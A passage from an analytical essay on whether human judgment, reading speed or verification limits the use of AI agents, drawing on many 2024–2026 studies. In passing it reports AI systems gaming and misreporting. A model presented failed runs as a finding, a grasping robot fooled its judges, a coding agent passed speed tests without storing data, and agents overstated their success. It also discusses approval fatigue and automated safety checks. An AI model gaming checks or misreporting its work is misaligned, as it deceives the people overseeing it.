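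These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same instruction can accomplish much more when the tool knows its user. The calculation also assumes that the user knows which 800 decisions the agent would get wrong, though few users could list them before seeing the program.

Real instructions may also give a tool less information than their length suggests. *Even Perfect Decoder-only BCIs will have less signal and precision*, a speculative note about brain implants, gives a guess of 100 to 1,000 useful bits about a person's taste from a half-hour session, which could carry 18,000 bits at ten bits per second. It suggests that most of the capacity would be used for pointing to the right object, repeating things and correcting errors. The note includes no measurements, but if the guess is roughly right, defaults have to supply still more of the result.

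### Defaults that serve the user and defaults that replace the user's wishes

A default serves users who would have chosen it themselves or do not care, but it overrides the wishes of those who would have chosen something else. If two people want different programs but send the same instruction to the same agent, they may receive the same program, and at least one of them will not get what they wanted.

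A model's defaults often serve its user well. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested AI agents that search for sources and write reports, and found that leaving the user's preferences out of the request usually made only a small difference. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) lists 54 cases in which a vaguer description of a programming task turned a failing program into one that passed its tests. These cases show that a model's defaults can be better than its user's wording, but they don't show how often that happens, because the list contains only successes.

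When just one essential detail was missing from a request or vague, many of the research agents' reports covered less of what the user needed, but their citations stayed about as accurate. A reader who checked only the references would therefore have no reason to suspect that a report had missed part of the question.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of different kinds of missing information. It uses 48 tasks written in full, along with versions in which the goal, the background or the rules are unclear or absent. Twenty combinations of an AI model and the software that runs it each attempted every version three times, making 20,160 runs in total. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the rules were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to the rules fell by 73.0 points.

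A user would probably notice the unfinished tasks. In the other runs the agent finishes the work, and only a record of its actions shows that it opened a file it should have left alone. Huang and colleagues deliberately gave the agents tools that could break the rules, and some versions never mentioned the rules, so the fall of 73 points does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. It shows how rarely they work out a restriction that nobody has told them about.

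Agents could ask for missing information, but they often don't know that anything is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that the competing meanings of an ambiguous request are present in the request itself, whereas nothing there shows that a fact is missing. A model can assume a value without saying so, and the error may appear only in the final answer. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions their agents did ask would let them complete some of the unfinished work but would not prevent most of the rule violations.

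Running the same instruction several times is not a reliable check either. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave three language models programming tasks with unclear descriptions. One task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. The models kept writing programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. On one set of simple tasks, models settled on a single wrong reading about 10% of the time with the original descriptions, and more than half the time with some deliberately unclear ones. Newer models now exist, and their percentages may differ. With any model, though, ten identical programs show only that it has a consistent default, so the user still has to compare the program with what they wanted.

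SpeakFaster makes it easy for users to compare the result with what they intended. They know which sentence they want, see all of it before the computer speaks it, and can spell out any word the model gets wrong. Checking the result helps less when people can't see the relevant part. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp them. The people judging it rewarded this apparent grasping until the researchers added lines to the picture that made depth easier to see.

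Someone with 5,000 bits to specify a large program should therefore not divide them evenly among its features. Agents often choose reasonable error messages unprompted, and a bad one is easy to spot and change. But a rule such as "never contact customers directly" takes only four words, or about 20 bits, and a user who leaves it out may learn of the mistake only from a customer.

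## Testing whether judgment is the scarcer input

The instruction "never contact customers directly" is only four words long, but the person writing it must already know that this rule needs stating. Many people who direct AI agents, including Osmani, think they run short of that kind of judgment long before they run short of speed. Such reports are hard to interpret because people also judge badly when they have too little time to think, and a shortage of judgment probably feels much like a shortage of speed.

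### Changing one input at a time

An experiment could test whether judgment or speed of instruction is scarcer by changing one while holding the other fixed. Suppose 400 people direct identical AI agents on the same software project. Half dictate their instructions, roughly three times as fast as the other half type theirs. Half of each group also gets a page of advice from someone who knows the future customers well. If the advice improves the software more than dictation does, judgment was the scarcer input, at least for these people and this project. The comparison could never be exact, because nobody knows what doubling someone's judgment would mean.

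The answer will also differ between people. Suppose someone makes n choices a day, each of which earns 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. If the person is right with probability q, they can expect to gain

n(2q − 1).

With 1,000 choices and q = 0.55, the gain is 100. Doubling the number of choices raises it to 200, and so does raising q to 0.60. With q = 0.95 the gain is 900, so perfect judgment would add only 100, while doubling the number of choices would add 900. Someone who is right half the time gains nothing at any speed, and someone who is right less often loses more by choosing faster.

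People who consider judgment scarcer often point out that achievement varies far more than speed. The fastest typists are only about four times as fast as the average one. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) surveyed 640 small-business owners in Kenya for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, and monthly profits at the 95th percentile were more than 20 times those at the 5th. Some of that gap must come from money, location and luck, but very little can come from how fast the owners make choices. This counts against the rate of choice as an explanation of achievement, though that rate could still limit every owner.

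### What one bit is worth

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) accounts for the consequences of decisions, which Shannon's measure leaves out. Howard defined the value of a piece of information as the result a person can expect when deciding with it, minus the result they can expect when deciding without it. Information that would not change the decision therefore has no value, however many bits it contains.

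In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what its cheapest rival will bid. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 (in millions of dollars, say), and the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the company bids lowest, it earns its bid minus the cost. Otherwise it earns nothing. With no further information, its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 0.281.

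If the company learns its exact cost before bidding, its expected profit rises by about 0.01, to 0.292. If it learns the rival's bid instead, it can bid just below the rival when the contract is worth having and stay out otherwise. Its expected profit then doubles to 0.563, so learning the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the cost. Yet the cost takes about 10 bits to specify to the nearest thousandth and the rival's bid about 11, so a person could convey either in about a second.

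A low rate thus matters little if the person conveys the most valuable bits first. Suppose an AI agent has seven equally long questions, and the answers are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Someone who has time for two and picks them at random gains about 36 on average. Doubling their rate lets them answer four, for an average gain of about 73. If they keep their old rate but pick the best two, they gain 96.

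For a person who already picks well, doubling the rate adds only 24, because none of the best questions are left. In the earlier calculation, good judgment made speed more valuable because there was always another equally important choice to make. Whether someone with good judgment would benefit from a faster channel therefore depends on how many important choices are waiting, which probably differs a great deal between, say, a novelist and an air traffic controller.

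### An economic model of tools and judgment

Howard takes the decision as given, but much of what people call judgment consists of noticing that there is a decision to make. Three economists separate the two in a formal model. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, consider someone who improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round, the person may or may not notice something that could be better. If they notice nothing, the work ends there. If they do notice something, they put effort e into changing it and can expect a net benefit of

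M = p(se; θ) × α × Δ − c(e; θ).

Here p is the probability that the change succeeds, s is the person's skill at carrying it out, θ is the quality of the tool, Δ is what a successful change can be worth, and c is the cost of the effort. The factor α is the person's payoff judgment, the probability that they know how to turn a success into something of value. A doctor with the right diagnosis, for example, may not know which treatment to give.

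The ability to notice improvements is opportunity judgment. If γ₀ is the probability of noticing the first one and γ the probability of noticing each later one, the whole process is worth

V = γ₀M / (1 − δγ),

where δ discounts benefits that come later. Suppose γ₀ and δ are both 1. Someone with γ = 0.5 gets 2M from the process, and someone with γ = 0.9 gets 10M. A tool that raises M by 2 is then worth 4 to one and 20 to the other.

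| Ability | Its role in the model | Effect of a better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation skill | How much a given effort achieves | Makes it less important |
| Opportunity judgment | Probability of noticing an improvement | Makes it more valuable |
| Payoff judgment | Probability of turning a success into value | Makes it more valuable only if changes succeed more often |

The condition on payoff judgment is needed because people put in less effort when they have a better tool. The tool makes success more likely at any given level of effort, but the drop in effort makes it less likely. In one version of the model, with p = √(se + θ) and an effort cost of e, these effects cancel exactly. The tool's whole benefit is then saved effort. Changes succeed as often as before, so payoff judgment is worth no more. In the medical example, diagnoses do become more accurate, so knowing the treatments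 becomes more valuable.

Some of these results follow almost directly from the assumptions. Agrawal and colleagues define a cognitive tool as one that lowers the return on further effort, and they assume that it also substitutes for skill. Opportunity judgment always complements the tool because they multiply the two together and assume the tool cannot change γ. That assumption suits a drawing program that relies on its user for ideas. An AI tool that suggests improvements also raises γ, perhaps most for people who notice little on their own, so it could narrow the differences that their model predicts it will widen.

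Agrawal and colleagues compare a person who uses a tool with a system that works alone, and conclude that better tools may make full automation less attractive. But they also assume that the automated system's judgment never exceeds the person's, and this assumption matters even more for the long run. Suppose the person notices each improvement with probability 0.8 and, for simplicity, later benefits count as much as immediate ones. A system whose probability is a tenth lower, at 0.72, gets 36% less from the process, while one whose probability is a tenth higher, at 0.88, gets 83% more. The model excludes the second case, so we can't use it to predict whether human judgment will stay ahead.

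The model also has no limit on bits per second. It could represent a slow channel only as extra effort, which good tools reduce. The model therefore explains why judgment might matter more as tools improve, but it doesn't measure how scarce judgment is now. For evidence, Agrawal and colleagues cite a university debating contest in which a researcher gave an AI tool to randomly chosen students. Weaker debaters mainly became clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility and refutation. These results are consistent with a tool that replaces skill at putting an argument into words and makes judgment about which argument to make more valuable. However, the scores did not measure that skill and judgment separately.

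### Business advice in Kenya

Otis and colleagues ran a larger experiment that measured revenues and profits. In 2023 they gave half of their 640 Kenyan business owners access through WhatsApp to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It was instructed to advise small Kenyan businesses. The other half received business training guides, which people rarely read. Owners could ask the adviser anything, and each answer offered three to five suggestions. The researchers then surveyed both groups four times over two months.

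On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But in the latest version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been in the weaker half beforehand did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than similar owners without it. Those in the stronger half may have done over 15% better.

The weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. According to the researchers' account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which raised costs or reduced margins without bringing in enough customers. The stronger owners picked ideas that suited their own business. For example, a cybercafe owner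 began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

The speed of choosing cannot explain this. The average owner received nearly 24 suggestions. Accepting or rejecting each of 24 suggestions takes at most 24 bits, or 2.4 seconds at ten bits per second, and the owners had weeks. Their results also look like the case where q is below one half, in which a person does worse when a tool offers more choices.

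It is less certain that judgment made the difference. The researchers randomly assigned the adviser but not judgment, and owners of stronger businesses differ in other ways. They may have had the cash to stock cold drinks, while a struggling owner could cut prices without spending anything. The evidence about who followed which advice is also exploratory, drawn from messages and survey answers. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that human coaches might help owners who lack the expertise to use AI advice well. Randomly assigning such coaches would test the judgment explanation directly.

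*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) describes an experiment close to that with 515 fast-growing startups. Both groups had the same AI tools and technical training, but firms in one group also learned how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those firms found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. Nobody became faster at giving instructions. The extra training improved something close to opportunity judgment, which the firms had evidently been short of. The 44% is not a gain in performance, because a firm still has to make money from the uses it finds.

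The result also suggests that judgment about opportunities is partly information that one firm can pass to another in a few lessons, so such judgment may not stay scarce for long.

### What AI models get wrong in real work

If judgment is the scarcer input, people will still run short of it when AI does the work, unless AI can supply judgment too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether it can on jobs its own staff do, such as designing charts and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October 2026 the best models met 65% of the criteria for work by an employee. The models did well at coding and data analysis and worse at open-ended tasks.

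The missing 35% can include mistakes in setting up experiments and interpreting their results. For example, GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Its speed and code were fine, but its report would have misled anyone who trusted it.

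A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two newer ones. None met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Still, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, compared with 65% for the leaders in October. Hughes and Alexander (2026) saw a similar pattern in 40 complete data science projects. Recent models did well on structured tasks but differed considerably on those that needed judgment.

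These tests measure models against the standards of skilled people, and an average user might not do better than the models. Someone who has never planned a research project might well get a better plan from a model that meets 82% of Epoch's criteria than by relying on their own judgment. The tests therefore show that expert judgment was still worth adding in late 2026, but they provide less evidence about whether other people's judgment was.

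### How long human judgment helped in chess

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played a match in which both he and his opponent could consult a computer. By 2005 there were "freestyle" tournaments, open to any mixture of people and machines. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won one of them, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov wrote that the amateurs' skill at directing their computers to look deeply into positions mattered more than strength at chess or computing power.

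For some years this was the standard example of human judgment improving a powerful tool. The amateurs won because they knew which lines to examine longer and which program to trust when two gave different answers, not because they typed faster.

Chess programs then became so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes the move worse. People still play correspondence chess with computer help, taking days over a move, but nearly all games between the leading players end in draws. The judgment that won the 2005 tournament was real and scarce, but the advantage it gave people had largely disappeared within about 15 years. Chess is an easy case for machines because the rules never change and every game has a clear result, so the same change could take longer elsewhere.

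Outside chess, the performance of mixed teams also depends on who is better alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone where people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

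One likely reason is that people couldn't tell when to trust the AI and when to overrule it, which also takes judgment. Most of the experiments asked for a decision, such as whether an image shows a disease, and all predate today's models, so the average loss of 0.23 may not hold for current tools. The pattern by relative ability is more general. It implies that a person's judgment stops improving a decision roughly when the AI's judgment becomes better, unless the person knows something about when the AI fails.

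### Predicting experiments and world events

Research takes scientists beyond what anyone knows, so their judgment might be harder for machines to match than that of chess players. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested part of this idea in *Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results*. They took summaries of recent neuroscience papers and wrote a second version of each with the findings changed. Language models picked the real version 81% of the time, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists.

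*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared how well a specially trained model and human experts could predict which of two ideas for improving AI would score better when tested. On ideas about language processing, the model was right 64% of the time and the experts 49%, which is no better than guessing. In both experiments, the machine was better than people at judging which choice would succeed.

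Models do less well at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals for which an experienced researcher had a clear preference. Other researchers agreed with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest were close to chance. When both proposals answered the same question, the models put too much weight on how well each one answered it. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs.

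The 77% is less impressive than it looks because the experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time before Baig and colleagues selected the clear cases. Discussing the proposals in pairs did not improve agreement overall, and it reached 68% only for judgments that an expert held with strong confidence after discussion. Because expert preference defines the right answer, the test can't show that a model judges better than the experts. *TastyBench* avoids this by asking models which papers will gain citations fastest. Models were poor at that as well, but its creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research.

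Forecasting contests have a clearer standard, because each question eventually gets an answer. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions about politics, business and technology. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. A year later their lead was 1.25 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, it was 0.26 points from May to August 2026, also too small to distinguish from chance. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI systems, an AI won for the first time in September, and another came second.

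Someone whose job is to judge which events are likely can therefore no longer count on doing it better than the tools. They can still use the forecasts to ease their own shortage of judgment, but they lose their advantage over other people.

### Choosing ends and predicting what will succeed

In all these contests, someone else had decided what counted as success. Chess players were trying to win, and forecasters were answering questions that Metaculus wrote. The owner of a car wash can learn from a forecast that one plan will probably bring in more money and another will leave her evenings free. But more accurate forecasts of both plans will not determine whether she prefers the money or the evenings.

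An AI model might of course predict her answer. Streaming services do this every day with films, and a model that knew her well might predict her choice better than her husband could. But the prediction is correct only if it matches what she wants, so her wishes remain the standard even when she is not the one who states them. (Philosophers who think that some ends are objectively mistaken would disagree. On their view, a machine could in principle know better than she does what she ought to want.)

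The low agreement among researchers in *TASTE* may arise because they expect different results from the same proposal, or because they expect the same results but care about different ones. A better forecast could resolve only the first kind of disagreement. An experimenter can't tell from the scores which kind it is, but could find out by telling the researchers how each project turned out and asking them to rank the proposals again. Any remaining disagreement would be mostly about which results matter.

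Stating a goal usually takes few bits. "I want my evenings free" has about 20 letters, or roughly 20 bits, which takes two seconds at ten bits per second. If people only had to choose goals, the rate would rarely limit them.

People can take much longer to work out what they want. The person who taught a drone to fly loops often disagreed with their own written formula after watching the flights. A model that treated the formula as that person's goal would have efficiently pursued the wrong thing, and the person could not have compared flights until there were some to watch.

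## Measuring the time spent reading and checking

Someone who compares drone flights has to watch them first, which takes much longer than choosing one. Picking the best of 1,024 reports takes ten bits, or one second at ten bits per second. But if each report has 300 words, reading all of them at the usual 238 words per minute takes more than 21 hours. The rate can therefore still limit people on the input side, because they need information about the options to choose well, and they take it in slowly. The same applies to verification, or checking whether a tool's result is what the user wanted.

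### Reading speed against agent output

At 238 words per minute, a person can read about 14,000 words in an hour, or 114,000 in an eight-hour day without a break. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, each instruction led to about ten actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and 2,400 words of output. Reading that much takes about ten minutes, so someone who read all the output could keep up with six instructions an hour, or 48 in the day.

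Danjou has five to twenty agents at work, each returning within a couple of minutes. If every return brings 2,400 words, five agents produce 360,000 words an hour, 25 times what he can read, and twenty agents produce 100 times what he can read. Few of his agents write code, so his real figures may be lower. Much of a coding agent's output is code or command logs, which people read more slowly than prose but seldom need to read in full.

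Someone who does read everything gains little from giving instructions faster. Typing 48 words at 120 words per minute takes 24 seconds, and reading the result takes ten minutes. Doubling the typing speed shortens the whole round by 2%, while doubling the reading speed shortens it by almost half.

Experienced users evidently don't read everything. Each instruction from users who seemed to be experts at the task produced 3,200 words, compared with 600 for novices, yet expert sessions ended in verifiable success more than twice as often. Experts probably know which parts of the output to look at. This reasoning is partly circular, though, because Anthropic's software rated expertise in part by what users asked the agent to verify.

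### Why unchecked use grows

Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgment to become more valuable as tools improve. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI to take over much of that judgment as well, which leaves verification as the lasting limit. They rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. The cost of automating task i is

c(automate) = i / K,

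where K combines computing power and recorded knowledge. A company automates the task when this cost falls below the wage w. The cost of checking the result is

c(check) = w × t / S,

where t is the time before a mistake would show up and S is the checker's experience. The company pays for a check only if it costs less than a budget B.

Suppose the wage is $100 an hour, S is 2 and the budget is $500. The company can afford to check any task whose mistakes show up within ten hours. Most programming errors fall within that limit, because a computer can detect them in milliseconds, but an investment that takes years to succeed or fail does not. Increasing K a thousandfold makes many more tasks cheap to automate but does not change the ten-hour limit.

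Unchecked use grows as a result. Suppose half of all tasks are cheap enough to check, and that this doesn't depend on how hard a task is. As the share of all tasks that agents can do cheaply rises from 20% to 80%, the share that goes unchecked rises from 10% to 40%. Companies still have a reason to use agents for these unchecked tasks, because they save the wages immediately, while other people may bear much of the harm from uncaught mistakes.

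Catalini and colleagues also think that experience will decline, because people gain it by doing the routine work that agents take over. In a simple version of their model, experience settles at

S = (T₁ + T₂) / d,

where T₁ is time spent on routine work, T₂ is time spent on deliberate practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. If agents take over half the routine work and nobody practices in any other way, S falls by half. Checking then costs twice as much, and the ten-hour limit shrinks to five.

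These results depend heavily on the assumption that more computing power lowers the cost of automation but not of checking. Catalini and colleagues do allow better monitoring tools to shorten t. Their formula includes a full wage for the whole time before a mistake shows up, although the checker can do other work while waiting. They justify this by pointing out that the checker remains responsible throughout, but the formula probably exaggerates the cost of slow checks. Reading faster doesn't help much when t is long, since an investor who reads a business plan in half the time still has to wait years for the outcome.

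### Rationing one person's attention

Someone with twenty agents has to decide which to attend to. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this decision for agents that each lack one piece of information. An agent can search old records for it, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask the person. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. Searching, asking, answering and waiting all have costs, and the aim is to minimize their expected total.

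Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on a question's own task, such as how urgent the task is, always gives the best order for answering questions. In their example, each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for task A and 1 for task B. The records have a 75% chance of containing the answer for A and a 10% chance for B. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. But if there is also a task C, which has a penalty of 0.5 per period and which only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its answer in the records, leaving the person free to help with C.

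Wang and colleagues therefore assign each pair of tasks a penalty equal to the extra loss from making the two share one person. Suppose the person is available half the time and two agents can do nothing until they get an answer. If each period of delay adds a loss of 4 for one agent and 1 for the other, the agent with the smaller loss waits two extra periods on average, so the penalty is 2. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy that used these penalties had an average loss only 0.07% above the lowest possible. Its loss was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, one of which was always to ask.

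Most of that saving came from each agent weighing its own costs sensibly. The prices saved only 1.1% on average compared with a policy that did this but ignored the other agents. The saving grew with group size, from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. In tests on real AI agents that were choosing suppliers, the prices saved 11% when the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, but no more than 2.5% in the other settings. Someone who can answer within moments therefore has little need for an elaborate queue.

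The calculation assumes that agents detect when information is missing and never act on a guess. Real agents often guess without detecting the gap, so *JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tests whether a second AI model, called Jarvis, can detect it for them. Jarvis watches the agents work. When it detects a decision that depends on what the user wants, it pauses the agent and asks the user one question. The test has 20 single-agent tasks and 10 multi-agent projects, and the need for the user's input becomes clear only as the work proceeds. Another AI model plays the user and answers from a hidden profile.

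With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent and GPT-5.6 Sol as Jarvis, the average score on single-agent tasks rose from 59 to 83 out of 100. Jarvis asked only 0.7 questions per task. Even a 20-word answer would carry just 100 bits, which take ten seconds to convey at ten bits per second. The gain on single-agent tasks ranged from 5 to 25 points across agents. GPT-5.6 Sol gained the least as an agent, even with a copy of itself as Jarvis.

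Asking less often can get more out of each question. On the projects, with the same agent, DeepSeek V4-Pro as Jarvis asked an average of 0.3 questions per project and raised the score by 12 points, or 41 per question. GPT-5.6 Sol asked one question per project and raised the score by 28 points. GPT-5.6 Sol is the better choice unless the person has very little attention to spare.

These gains are probably larger than most users would see. Chen and Chen chose tasks that contain a decision for the user, and their simulated user always has a clear preference. They also compared Jarvis with a condition in which the user is unavailable after the first request, so the gain includes the benefit of asking at all as well as the benefit of asking at the right moment.

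### How much an approval can convey

Many tools use a cruder method, asking the user to approve each action that might be risky. Each answer is yes or no, so it carries at most one bit. If the user says yes 95% of the time, the entropy formula gives at most 0.29 bits per answer. If the user would approve anything, the answers carry no information and the user isn't actually steering the tool.

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to take a particular action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each answer therefore carries at most 0.19 bits on average. But when the agent presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time, so their answer carries up to 0.96 bits, five times as much. Users also see the plan before the work starts, when changing it takes the least effort.

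The 0.19 bits include rejections unrelated to danger. To measure how well people spot danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous and people reject 3% of the safe ones. Each answer then gives about 0.0015 bits of information about whether the command is dangerous. Knowing for certain would take 0.08 bits, more than fifty times as much.

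The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than real users would. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, the share of dangerous commands the testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if people stop reading what they approve.

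The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

People steer much more actively when they respond to finished work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns and objected to its work in about 46%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. Knowing whether a user objected gives almost one bit of information, and the wording of the objection adds more. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users had to find most of the problems themselves.

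Users evidently missed some problems in the code. In 41% of sessions, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that users kept. A scanning program found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in these sessions, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code. Users objected about equally often in both kinds of session. They could see when a program failed to do what they asked, but a security weakness usually has no visible effect until someone exploits it.

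### Signs that someone has stopped checking

Someone who approves nearly everything may still be checking, because a good agent makes few mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many the person catches. Someone who misses ten in a row very probably catches fewer than about a quarter of such errors. Employers can also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work is more complicated. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start changing their behaviour just to score well. For example, a reviewer could leave the page open for longer without reading any more of it.

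Several things make people stop checking. Repeated requests cause approval fatigue, in which people pay less and less attention to what they approve. Automation bias leads them to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. People who only watch a process also lose track of it, so they are poorly prepared to step in when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Operators get less practice as the machine improves, but they still have to handle its rare failures.

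One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it works. This difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation. Much of their evidence also comes from older kinds of automation or from people's own reports. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people should record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, review related changes together instead of one at a time, take breaks, and regularly do some of the work without AI.

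Reading faster would not help someone who approves requests without reading them. That person is limited by attention, and getting fewer requests would help more than getting requests that are quicker to read.

### Cheap checks and what they leave to trust

People don't have to read everything if they can check the result in some other way, most simply by reading a summary. Reading a 240-word summary instead of the full 2,400 words takes one minute instead of ten. A user can also ask for particular facts. In *JarvisBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96 out of 100 for its answers to questions about work in progress, although an AI model marked them. But a user who relies on a summary has to trust that it includes everything important. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, a research organisation, which found that agents overstated their success in 1.8% of the *SWE-chat* sessions.

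Software tests save even more reading. A 100,000-line program with 4 million characters is as long as 800,000 words, which would take 56 hours to read at the speed of ordinary prose. A 1,000-word description of what the program must do takes four minutes. If a computer can test the program against the description, the person only has to read the description and check that the tests cover it. A machine-checked proof covers every case the description allows, including those nobody thought to test.

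According to *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the person must still trust that the stated requirements match what people want and that the assumptions about the program's surroundings match the real world. The person must also trust the program that checks the proof, but this is usually the least concerning of the three, because that program can be small and many people can examine it.

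In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every test, but it didn't store the data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated each value when a test requested it. Nobody had written down that the program must keep its users' data, because that seemed too obvious. More varied test data would have exposed this trick. Proving that the program met the written requirements would not have helped, since it did meet them under the conditions they assumed.

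A program that passes its tests can also fail later because the software around it changes. Krentsel and colleagues describe a program that runs correctly until an update to other software leaves it with too little memory. They therefore want people to keep watching a program after release and to revise the requirements and tests when it does something unacceptable. This takes far less reading than going through all the code, but people learn of some mistakes only after the program is in use.

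People can also save time by letting AI do the checking. Many programmers already do, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 11,579 sessions in which they had the agent do some of the work of understanding and validating code. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence, because AI models may share blind spots. Krentsel and colleagues point out that extra AI reviewers can't remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements.

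However, shared blind spots don't make an AI check worse than a human one. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that it is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it still lets 11% through. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed.

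## Comparing people and AI on the same terms

In that experiment people and a machine did the same job, and the machine did it better. Direct comparisons like this are the fairest, but nobody has made them for most kinds of work, so writers often compare speeds instead. The method that gives ten bits per second for an expert typist also works for a language model, and gives a far higher rate.

### A language model counted as a typist

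Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about four characters of English. At one bit per character, a model that writes 100 tokens per second produces 400 bits per second, as much as 40 expert typists. One bit per character is a little high for both people and models. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates 0.77 bits per character for human text and 0.74 for text by OpenAI's GPT-5. At those rates, an expert typist produces 7.7 bits per second and the model produces 296, as much as 38 typists.

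In real projects, models work in groups and often have to wait. Anthropic describes how an unreleased Claude model attempted the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and produced a new lower bound. The model generated 31 million tokens over two sessions. The second session lasted a day and a half and used about 60 subagents, instances of the model that each did part of the work. Even if every token came from that session, the average was only about 240 tokens per second, or 960 bits per second. If all 60 subagents worked throughout, each averaged at most 16 bits per second, hardly more than a person speaking. They probably spent much of the time running programs and waiting for the results. On this project, the model's speed advantage came mostly from running many subagents at once, day and night.

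A data centre can run many more copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a speed of about 1,000 tokens per second for Llama 3.1, a 2024 Meta model, running on 16 chips. The method used for the typist puts that at 4,000 bits per second. Sending the same tokens uncompressed takes 17 bits each, or 17,000 bits per second, and good compression would probably bring this below 1,000. The chips do the same work in all three cases, and the figures differ only because each assumes a receiver with a different ability to predict the text.

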